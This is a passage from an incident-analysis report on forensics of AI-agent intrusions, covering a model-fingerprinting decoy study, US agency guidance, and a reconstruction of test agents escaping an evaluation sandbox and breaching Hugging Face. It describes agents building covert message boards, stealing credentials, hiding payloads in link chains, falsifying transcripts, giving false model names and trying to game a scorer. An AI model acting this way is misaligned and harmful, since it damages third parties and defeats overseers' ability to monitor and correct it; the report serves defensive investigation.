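Responders may also want to know which model an intruder used and which harness (the program that runs the model's commands). With both, they could look for links between separate incidents and run the same combination in a cyber range. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, November 2026) tests whether a defender can infer both from what reaches the target, without seeing the agent's messages or querying its model.

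The researchers built decoy services that seemed to hold something valuable, such as keys for managing electricity substations. To get it, an agent had to do things that produced identifying evidence. One decoy used MCP, a protocol that connects AI agents to tools. It required a model name before it would open a session, then requested short texts, such as an operator's log entry and a note on how to undo a change. A separate decoy tested the harness by leaving a request unanswered for 150 seconds, because harnesses wait different lengths of time before cancelling a command.

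The software identified a model from its writing by counting sequences of two to five characters in the agent's texts, averaging the counts over the run, and choosing the known model with the most similar average. The combined method used the declared model name if the agent gave a valid one, and otherwise used the writing. The attackers were 15 models in four harnesses, and their seven tasks ranged from finding vulnerabilities to gaining access quietly.

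| Evidence | Runs with the right model |
|---|---|
| Declared name | 84–90% |
| Writing alone | 36–54% |
| Both | 90–92% |

Random guessing would be right about 7 percent of the time. The combined results held up on a harness or task that the classifier had not seen in training. Fixed rules based on the harness decoy identified the right harness in 92 percent of runs. That figure covers only four harnesses, and one of them, Claude Code, ran only Claude Opus 5.

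In 32 percent of runs, the agent declared at least one false name without being instructed to, often that of a retired model. In one run, Grok-4.6 introduced itself 123 times under 69 different strings. Taking the first declared name at face value identified the model correctly in 76 percent of runs. Ignoring placeholders and a list of commonly borrowed names raised this to 89 percent. A single model name in an ordinary log therefore gives an investigator a lead but isn't enough to identify the model.

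The researchers then told six models to conceal their identity and give one of three false names. The agents gave the false name in 92 percent of these runs.

| Method | No instruction | Told to give a false name |
|---|---|---|
| Declared name | 95% | 8% |
| Writing alone | 81% | 77% |
| Both, accepting any valid name | 100% | 8% |
| Both, accepting only names of known models | 100% | 79% |

The agents' writing thus remained useful when their declarations did not. The 77 percent probably overstates how well the classifier would do on a new attacker, because it had already seen runs with the same models, harnesses and task. In the main experiment, which always held some runs back, classification from writing alone was correct in about half of the runs or fewer. The improvement in the last row also depends on the test's design, because all three false names belonged to models outside the 15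 and a rule that accepts only known names was bound to reject them.

These results come from services designed to make an agent identify itself. They don't transfer directly to logs from ordinary services such as file servers, which don't prompt an intruder to write prose. One of the decoys recorded shell commands, but Pasquini and colleagues didn't try to identify models from them. They describe an earlier study, *Trace* (Ediga and Chattopadhyay, 2026), which used shell commands from a decoy and identified the correct model family in 98 percent of sessions. That test was easier because it used seven models, each from a different family, in a single scenario.

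Identifying the model doesn't identify the attacker, because many people use the same models and harnesses. Knowing the model is most useful alongside other evidence, such as shared addresses or reused scripts.

### What US agencies ask organisations to keep

An organisation that runs AI agents can preserve the evidence that victims lack. On 16 October 2026, the US standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published guidance for such organisations, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. It sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The agencies define a "super intelligence" agent as a system of one or more generative models with software that lets it use tools. This definition covers the AI agents in this report.

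The fifth practice is to collect, retain and analyse evidence. It belongs to the response stage, as does stopping the unwanted activity. In the detection stage, organisations should monitor for unexpected activity, and they should validate and secure their monitors, because evidence is of little use if the agent could have changed it.

Several of the detailed recommendations for preparation also affect what investigators will find later:

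- Organisations should limit agents' network access and send any traffic they need through a monitored gateway. The gateway can then keep a record outside the agent's own machine.
- They should map the ways an agent could keep access or communicate without authorisation, with particular attention to copies of model weights and to running a model unmonitored. The map would tell investigators which records to check first.
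- They should use single-use machines where possible. This limits the damage an agent can do, but discarding a machine also discards its local logs, so the logs have to go elsewhere first.
- They should agree in advance on indicators and severity scores for incidents, and set up a channel through which outsiders can report them.

The reporting channel matters for reconstruction because the developer has the transcript, while the victim has the logs of what the commands did. Another practice is for organisations to coordinate with affected parties, which gives both sides a reason to compare records. If they do, they can apply the scoring method above to a real incident.

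Earlier interagency guidance on AI agents suggests recording agents' reasoning and tool use, and combining the logs of individual agents into one readable log for the whole system, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Reasoning records could help explain why an agent chose an action. Investigators also need the original logs, because combining them can hide which agent acted and when.

The October practices deal with "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take. The term covers an agent that breaks out of a test and enters another company's network, but not one that a criminal orders into the same network, even though the victim's logs might look identical. *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is fair with regard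 to evidence, because a criminal has no reason to keep or share the agent's transcript, and the victim then has to depend on its own logs and whatever the model's provider has kept.

In November 2026, NIST published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a report on an AI incident workshop that had more than 400 participants. The report lists monitoring and evidence collection among the subjects for further work, along with an update of SP 800-61, the agency's general guide to responding to cybersecurity incidents.

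## One AI-run intrusion seen through four sets of records

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, Hugging Face had its own logs, and the agents had also left traces on public websites. Four groups have since published reconstructions from different records, so the case shows how much an account of an intrusion depends on which records the investigators have.

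The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into a program through a specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from each other. But they could reach an internal server that supplied software packages. On 8 July they began using it to leave each other messages, and they also found a way through it to the internet. There they took over a machine rented by a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base. On 10 July they found Hugging Face credentials that people had left exposed online. On 11 July they got into Hugging Face's production servers, and over the next two days they reached its internal network and private code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

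### The records behind each reconstruction

Hugging Face, the victim, published its reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. Much of the evidence came from outside the company. According to a long extract in Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from the machine at Modal while stopping the intrusion, then matched them to its own records, mainly from the servers that process datasets. Few victims will have logs from the machine an intruder operates from. The logs Hugging Face retrieved were incomplete, though, and the agents also reached the company by other routes, which only its own systems could have recorded.

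OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* uses evidence from the agents' side of the intrusion: records of the test runs, the package server's storage, alerts from OpenAI's monitoring tools, and files from an outside account where the agents kept data and stolen credentials. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped check the main findings. The report counts results, such as commands run on 41 of Hugging Face's dataset servers and four private code repositories downloaded, but gives no total for actions. The figure of 41 seems to rest largely on messages that the agents' control program sent back from each server, so a server where the program ran but sent no message could be missing. OpenAI also had an obvious interest in how readers would judge its conduct.

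METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, sent three people to OpenAI's offices for six days in all. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board with more than 70,000 messages and files. To test their coverage, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent action that produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95 percent of the messages, but that because of gaps in the transcripts they could see only a little over 90 percent of the activity on the board. The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, although every case the investigators found was a small test.

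OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered, agreed on its seven questions with the investigators, and could redact non-public information from the report. The damage to Hugging Face's systems was outside the investigation's scope, so Wijk and colleagues took many technical details of the attack from the two companies.

The fourth reconstruction, Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face* (25 September 2026), used only public data. Three of its eight authors run a startup whose product OpenAI's agents had tried to use in June. While looking into that, they found a chain of links on a public link-shortening service. Each link held a fragment of code and the address of the next link. The team scanned millions of links and decoded more than 80,000 payloads, the scripts and other content the agents had split across links.

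Hugging Face confirmed that the payloads matched evidence from its own investigation. It already knew that the agents had used link shorteners, but it did not know about this list of links, which had been public for more than two months. A payload is evidence that an agent prepared something, and usually that the agent tried to run it, but not that the attempt worked. The data leave out fragments that the team could not decode, and the public version also omits credentials, personal information and details of Hugging Face's infrastructure. Outsiders can therefore check the general pattern better than what happened on a particular server.

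### Why the counts can't be added or ranked

| Count | What one unit is |
|---|---|
| 17,613 actions | One step that Hugging Face recovered, such as a shell command or a submission to the evaluation |
| About 6,280 clusters | A group of those actions, averaging fewer than three |
| More than 70,000 messages and files | One complete text or file on the agents' main message board |
| About 1,300 transcripts | One agent's run, often millions of tokens long |
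| More than 80,000 payloads | One piece of content that the Swarm traces team rebuilt from a chain of links |

The exact total in the first row comes from Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of its timeline.

Suppose an agent runs a command on the machine at Modal to fetch a script through a chain of links, then posts the result on the message board. Hugging Face could count one action, Swarm traces one payload, and METR and Redwood one message. Adding the three counts would treat a single step as three. Hugging Face told the Swarm traces team that the payloads duplicated ones it already had, so some of this overlap is real.

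The counts also depend on what the investigators treated as one unit. Agents sent files over the message board in pieces, and Wijk and colleagues identified 5,855 files spread over 1,048,169 entries, or about 179 entries per file. The almost one million links that the agents created were also pieces. Comparing message board entries with the 80,000 payloads would make the board look about 13 times as busy as the link shortener. Comparing entries with links, or complete messages with payloads, makes the two look about equal. None of these comparisons shows which channel mattered more to the attack.

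Hugging Face's total also mixes different kinds of activity. Miggo's *An autonomous agent ran 17,600 actions against Hugging Face*, a security vendor's commentary on the timeline, reports that 2,911 of the actions, about 17 percent, were direct command execution. That figure is a better starting point than the total for comparing the intrusion with the campaigns that Unit 42 measured in commands, but a tester would still have to check that both groups counted commands the same way.

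Nor do all of the actions belong to the break-in itself. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists the daily totals:

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's test environment and setting up a base |
| 10 July | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 July | 7,677 | Entering Hugging Face and spreading |
| 12 July | 3,892 | Internal network and source code |
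| 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data, keeping access and cleaning up |

The agents took 4,914 actions, or 28 percent of the total, in the first two days, and did not get inside Hugging Face until the third. An estimate of the footprint on Hugging Face's own machines would have to exclude most of these early actions and add the log entries that the remaining actions produced, but nobody has published those entries.

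The 17,613 actions average only about 25 for each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack. Many of these agents ran for days, so they must have done far more. They did much of it in their own test environments and on the message board, where Hugging Face had no logs. The total is best read as the part of the operation that one victim could recover. Its share of all the agents' actions (the recall, in the terms of the previous section) is unknown. Matching Hugging Face's list to OpenAI's transcripts could give an estimate, but neither company has published such a comparison.

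### Which systems the agents reached

Hugging Face's logs are the best evidence of what happened on its machines, and OpenAI's records add some details of what the agents took. The two accounts mostly agree, but they measure the extent of the access in different units. OpenAI counts 41 servers that ran the agents' commands. According to noze's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents kept a foothold on eleven nodes, the larger machines on which the servers run. Both figures can be right, since one node can host several servers.

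Other differences are harder to reconcile. According to noze, a single stolen credential gave the agents administrator rights over several clusters, or groups of machines managed together. OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one cluster and describes part of that access as read-only. It also reports that the agents created privileged programs in other clusters. The credential may have carried rights that the agents never used. The wider description is safer for a victim deciding what to rebuild, while a tester who wants to know what the agents did needs the narrower one.

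The accounts of the source code also differ. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits or branches, while OpenAI describes an agent modifying a private repository and opening a draft request to merge the change. Someone closed the request and deleted the branch before any merge. If the reviewers checked only what remained in the repositories, they would have missed the deleted branch, just as a disk comparison misses PsExec's temporary service.

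Network records helped limit the estimate of the damage. Hugging Face found that the agents had read an internal database, and used its flow logs to rule out a bulk copy. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, warns against reading such findings too broadly, since data can leave without a bulk copy appearing in the logs that someone reviewed. OpenAI reports, for example, that on 12 July an agent downloaded a 731-megabyte private benchmark file from a user's account, and that others moved smaller amounts through public datasets. These transfers don't contradict Hugging Face's finding, which covers only the database and not the whole intrusion.

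The number of stolen credentials is uncertain too. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent that found two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July and posted them on the message board. OpenAI describes an agent that did the same with 14 that day. These are probably the same discovery, and perhaps only two of the 14 were useful to the agents. Responders who had only the lower figure might not have revoked the other twelve.

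Swarm traces adds detail about what the agents were trying to do inside these systems. It reports that they searched Slack, Hugging Face's internal messaging service, for information on their evaluation. OpenAI separately lists the messaging platform among the services the agents accessed. A payload is good evidence of what the agents did when another record supports it in this way, and is otherwise evidence of an attempt.

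### Putting the events in order

No single reconstruction has reliable times for the whole operation. Hugging Face's timeline gives times to the minute for events recorded in its own logs or Modal's. The transcripts that METR and Redwood received had no times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times and checked their method against exact times for 20 actions. These estimates are less precise but cover discoveries and decisions that left no trace at Hugging Face.

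| Time (UTC) | Event | Account |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July, 04:01 | Agents run commands with full privileges on the machine at Modal | noze |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent starts the search that finds exposed Hugging Face credentials | Wijk and colleagues |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent reads files from a Hugging Face server | Wijk and colleagues |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on a server | Wijk and colleagues |
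| 11 July, 19:53 | Agents gain full control of a node | noze |
| 11 July, 22:43 | A stolen credential gives administrator access to clusters | noze |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop running | Wijk and colleagues |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recovered action | noze |

The records agree on the general sequence, and both Hugging Face's actions and the agents' messages peaked on 11 July. OpenAI places the theft of what seems to be the same administrator credential "shortly before midnight", over an hour later than 22:43 if both times refer to the same event and use the same time zone. A gap of that size doesn't change the general sequence, but it would matter to someone using the timeline to link a credential to the actions that followed within minutes.

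By early on 12 July, all eleven agents that the METR and Redwood analysis identified as the main coordinators of the attack had stopped. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face still recorded 3,892 actions that day, more than on the first day, so its logs alone, though accurate, gave little reason to suspect that most of the attackers had gone. A defender who saw activity fall by half might well have attributed the drop to a new firewall rule.

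### From one agent seeking answers to hundreds studying a scorer

The public account of the attacker changed three times in six weeks. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an autonomous agent system working through many short-lived environments. The company did not know which model powered the system, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an openly available model without restrictions.

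The second version came on 21 July, when OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes this identification as the part Hugging Face could not supply. Neither company could easily have established it alone. After an alert about its own systems, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted Hugging Face on 20 July so that it could revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI realised the two incidents were one during the exchange about the revoked credentials. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether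 the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

The two companies held the same stolen credentials and had found the same storage account. That overlap is much stronger evidence of who ran the agents than a match between the agents' writing style and a known model's.

Hugging Face's timeline of 27 July then described the actions of a single agent. The company inferred that the agent had guessed Hugging Face might host the solutions to its test, and had broken in to steal them. The extracts skybrian collected in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* describe how the agent rebuilt its tools and carried on, even though each short-lived environment started from scratch.

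A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The board probably explains the continuity Hugging Face saw, because agents posted credentials, tools and findings there, so one could continue where another had stopped. They also shared the machine at Modal, which made their work look as if it came from one place. In host and network logs, hundreds of agents sharing information this way can be hard to distinguish from one agent that remembers its earlier work.

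The count of 700 is fairly solid because it is based on transcripts. The investigators received a fuller set on their last visit, which let them trace almost any message to the agent that wrote it. They found that a name on the board usually belonged to one agent throughout. Of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent took part, some perhaps only briefly. Swarm traces also gives a figure of 700 agents, but it appeared a month later and probably took the number from METR and Redwood rather than counting independently. Hugging Face's figure of 6,280 counts clusters, not agents.

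Accounts of the motive also differ. Hugging Face thought the aim was to steal solutions, and OpenAI's report also describes agents looking for answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret value that counted as proof of success. They wrongly believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any value they had not obtained through the intended flaw. Many were also convinced their task was impossible. An answer key would have been little use to them, but other models' recorded test runs might have revealed how the scorer judged success.

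Figures from OpenAI fit this explanation. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22 percent) had never been solved by any model, but these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent that can't solve its task has more reason than others to look for a way around the scoring.

Hugging Face based its version on which data the agents chose. The only customer content they accessed was in five datasets. One copy of the timeline describes these as holding challenge solutions, and another describes only names and files that suggest a connection with the challenges and solutions. Either would attract an agent looking for clues about the scorer as well as one looking for answers, so the choice of target can't separate the two motives. METR and Redwood's account is better supported because the agents' reasoning does help to distinguish them, though AI models did most of the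 reading. That account describes the main motive of a large group, and some agents may still have hoped to find a solution.

### Alarms and escalation

Several alarms went off before and during the intrusion. After a person notices an alert, the next step is escalation, which means reporting it to people who can act on it, with enough urgency that they do.

| Date | What raised the alarm | What followed |
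|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A sweep of network ports inside OpenAI's research environment | Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue |
| 4–5 July | Overload of the package server, then a monitoring alert | OpenAI took the server offline and resumed cyber evaluations on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Related signals across Hugging Face's security tools | The alert's priority was too low to page staff |
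| 19 July | Unusual identity-related API calls inside OpenAI | OpenAI stopped the evaluations and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

Detection worked on 27 June, when a monitoring tool picked up the port sweep. Responders found that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. This explanation was largely right, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop. OpenAI took the server offline eight days after the alert.

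On 4 July the agents' heavy use made the package server unavailable. After the alert the next day, responders found an unauthorised user and other signs that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI shut the server down, kept a copy of its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and replaced the server. According to its report, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate the message board or what it meant. The on-call staff had known about the board for more than a week. New runs began on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had built a new message board on the replacement server.

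None of the alerts in OpenAI's report came from the attack on Hugging Face. The 27 June alert concerned an earlier run, and the 19 July alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure, six days after Hugging Face had locked out the agents that attacked it. During the attack on Hugging Face, agents sent tens of thousands of messages through the new package server, but the report mentions no alert between 7 and 19 July.

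At Hugging Face, an AI model sorts security alerts, and the company says that correlating several signals revealed the intrusion. Miggo reports that the resulting alert's priority was too low to page the on-call team, while noze reads the same timeline as a failure to correlate the signals during the attack. Hugging Face's own disclosure better supports Miggo's reading. So does the company's remedy, which was to ensure that a serious signal pages someone within minutes on any day of the week. Weekend coverage matters because the agents carried out 44 percent of their recovered actions on Saturday 11 July, and about 46 hours passed between their first command on a Hugging Face server and the last recovered action on Monday.

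Recording only the first alert would overstate how well both companies responded, and recording only the lockout would make a delay caused by people or priority settings look like a sensor failure. Testers should record the times of the first alert, the first notice by a person and the first step that limited the intruder, along with who had the authority to take that step. In most published tests of AI attackers, the defender can act as soon as it detects something, so this kind of delay can't occur.

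The alarms also offer some evidence about which traces get attention. A wide port sweep raised one, which fits the limited evidence that scan breadth predicts detection. The volume of activity raised another, but only after it had brought down a server that people needed. At Hugging Face, by contrast, most of the agents' attempts failed, and the company says the noise from these failures hid the successful path. The additional events created more chances for an alert but also left staff with more to sort through.

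### An unusual attacker

These agents differed from most intruders in ways that affect every figure above. Hundreds of copies of closely related models worked at once, some with large enough budgets to run for several days. About 95 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and to work with other agents. During training, some agents had learned to leave each other notes in shared systems. A criminal with a single agent and a limited budget would probably leave far fewer traces.

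The agents also had little reason to hide from human defenders. When Wijk and colleagues saw agents reason about changing records, the target was always the automated scorer. Swarm traces reports that agents tried to remove traces of their work, but nobody had instructed them to stay unnoticed. The case is therefore weak evidence about how easily defenders would find an agent with such instructions.

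OpenAI's safeguards were off as well. It later built an evaluation in which its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software it uses for customers. The incident therefore can't be used to estimate how often agents in ordinary use would do something similar.

This case shows that an intrusion can leave thousands of recorded actions without bringing a prompt response, and that a victim with good logs cannot always tell how many attackers it faced. However, one case is too few to estimate how detectable such intrusions are. If defenders fail to respond within a day in the only intrusion observed, the 95 percent confidence interval for their failure rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent, even assuming the intrusion was typical.

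The evidence was also unusually good because the developer came forward, kept the transcripts and let outsiders read them. If it had not, the public would probably still have Hugging Face's account of one agent stealing answers, and investigators would have had little in their own records to correct it.

### AI models as investigators

Hugging Face judged it impractical to reconstruct 17,600 actions by hand, so it had AI agents go through the action log to build the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company estimates that the work took hours instead of the usual days.

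Decoding made a particularly large difference because the agents had split, compressed and encrypted much of what they sent. According to noze, a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the exposed secrets, and the rest appeared once investigators had reproduced the agents' encoding. Responders who stopped after the first search would have had no sign that their list was incomplete.

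The logs also contained misleading material. SANS, a security training organisation, describes log events full of the agents' monologues and benchmark code that looked like attack tools. It recommends rebuilding machines from known clean copies rather than reconstructing an attack path that may be partly imaginary. That is sensible advice for the machines, but responders still need to reconstruct enough of the attack to learn which passwords the intruder read and which files left the company.

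Hugging Face first tried commercial models for the analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. Investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the safeguards could not distinguish a responder from an attacker. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, and ran it on its own computers, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. Hugging Face says it is not arguing against safeguards on commercial models, but it advises defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it.

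METR and Redwood met the same obstacle inside OpenAI, where cyber safeguards interfered with their analysis until the company gave them access to GPT-5.6 Sol without those safeguards. OpenAI also raised their usage limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. They estimate that they used about $400,000 of free credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Independent investigators without the developer's help could not have had this access, and most could not have afforded the usage.

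The AI analysts worked quickly but made mistakes. One missed a large amount of data while preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. For example, one agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under a harmless description, and an analyst's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst then suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because other agents had approved the change.

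GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had carried out the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident that they would have caught it. They believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but there were over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, too many for people to review carefully in six days. A team in the same position could have people read a random sample of transcripts in full and publish how often they confirm the AI analysts' findings. It could also give the same transcripts to a model from another developer, which would at least not be reviewing its own copies' work.
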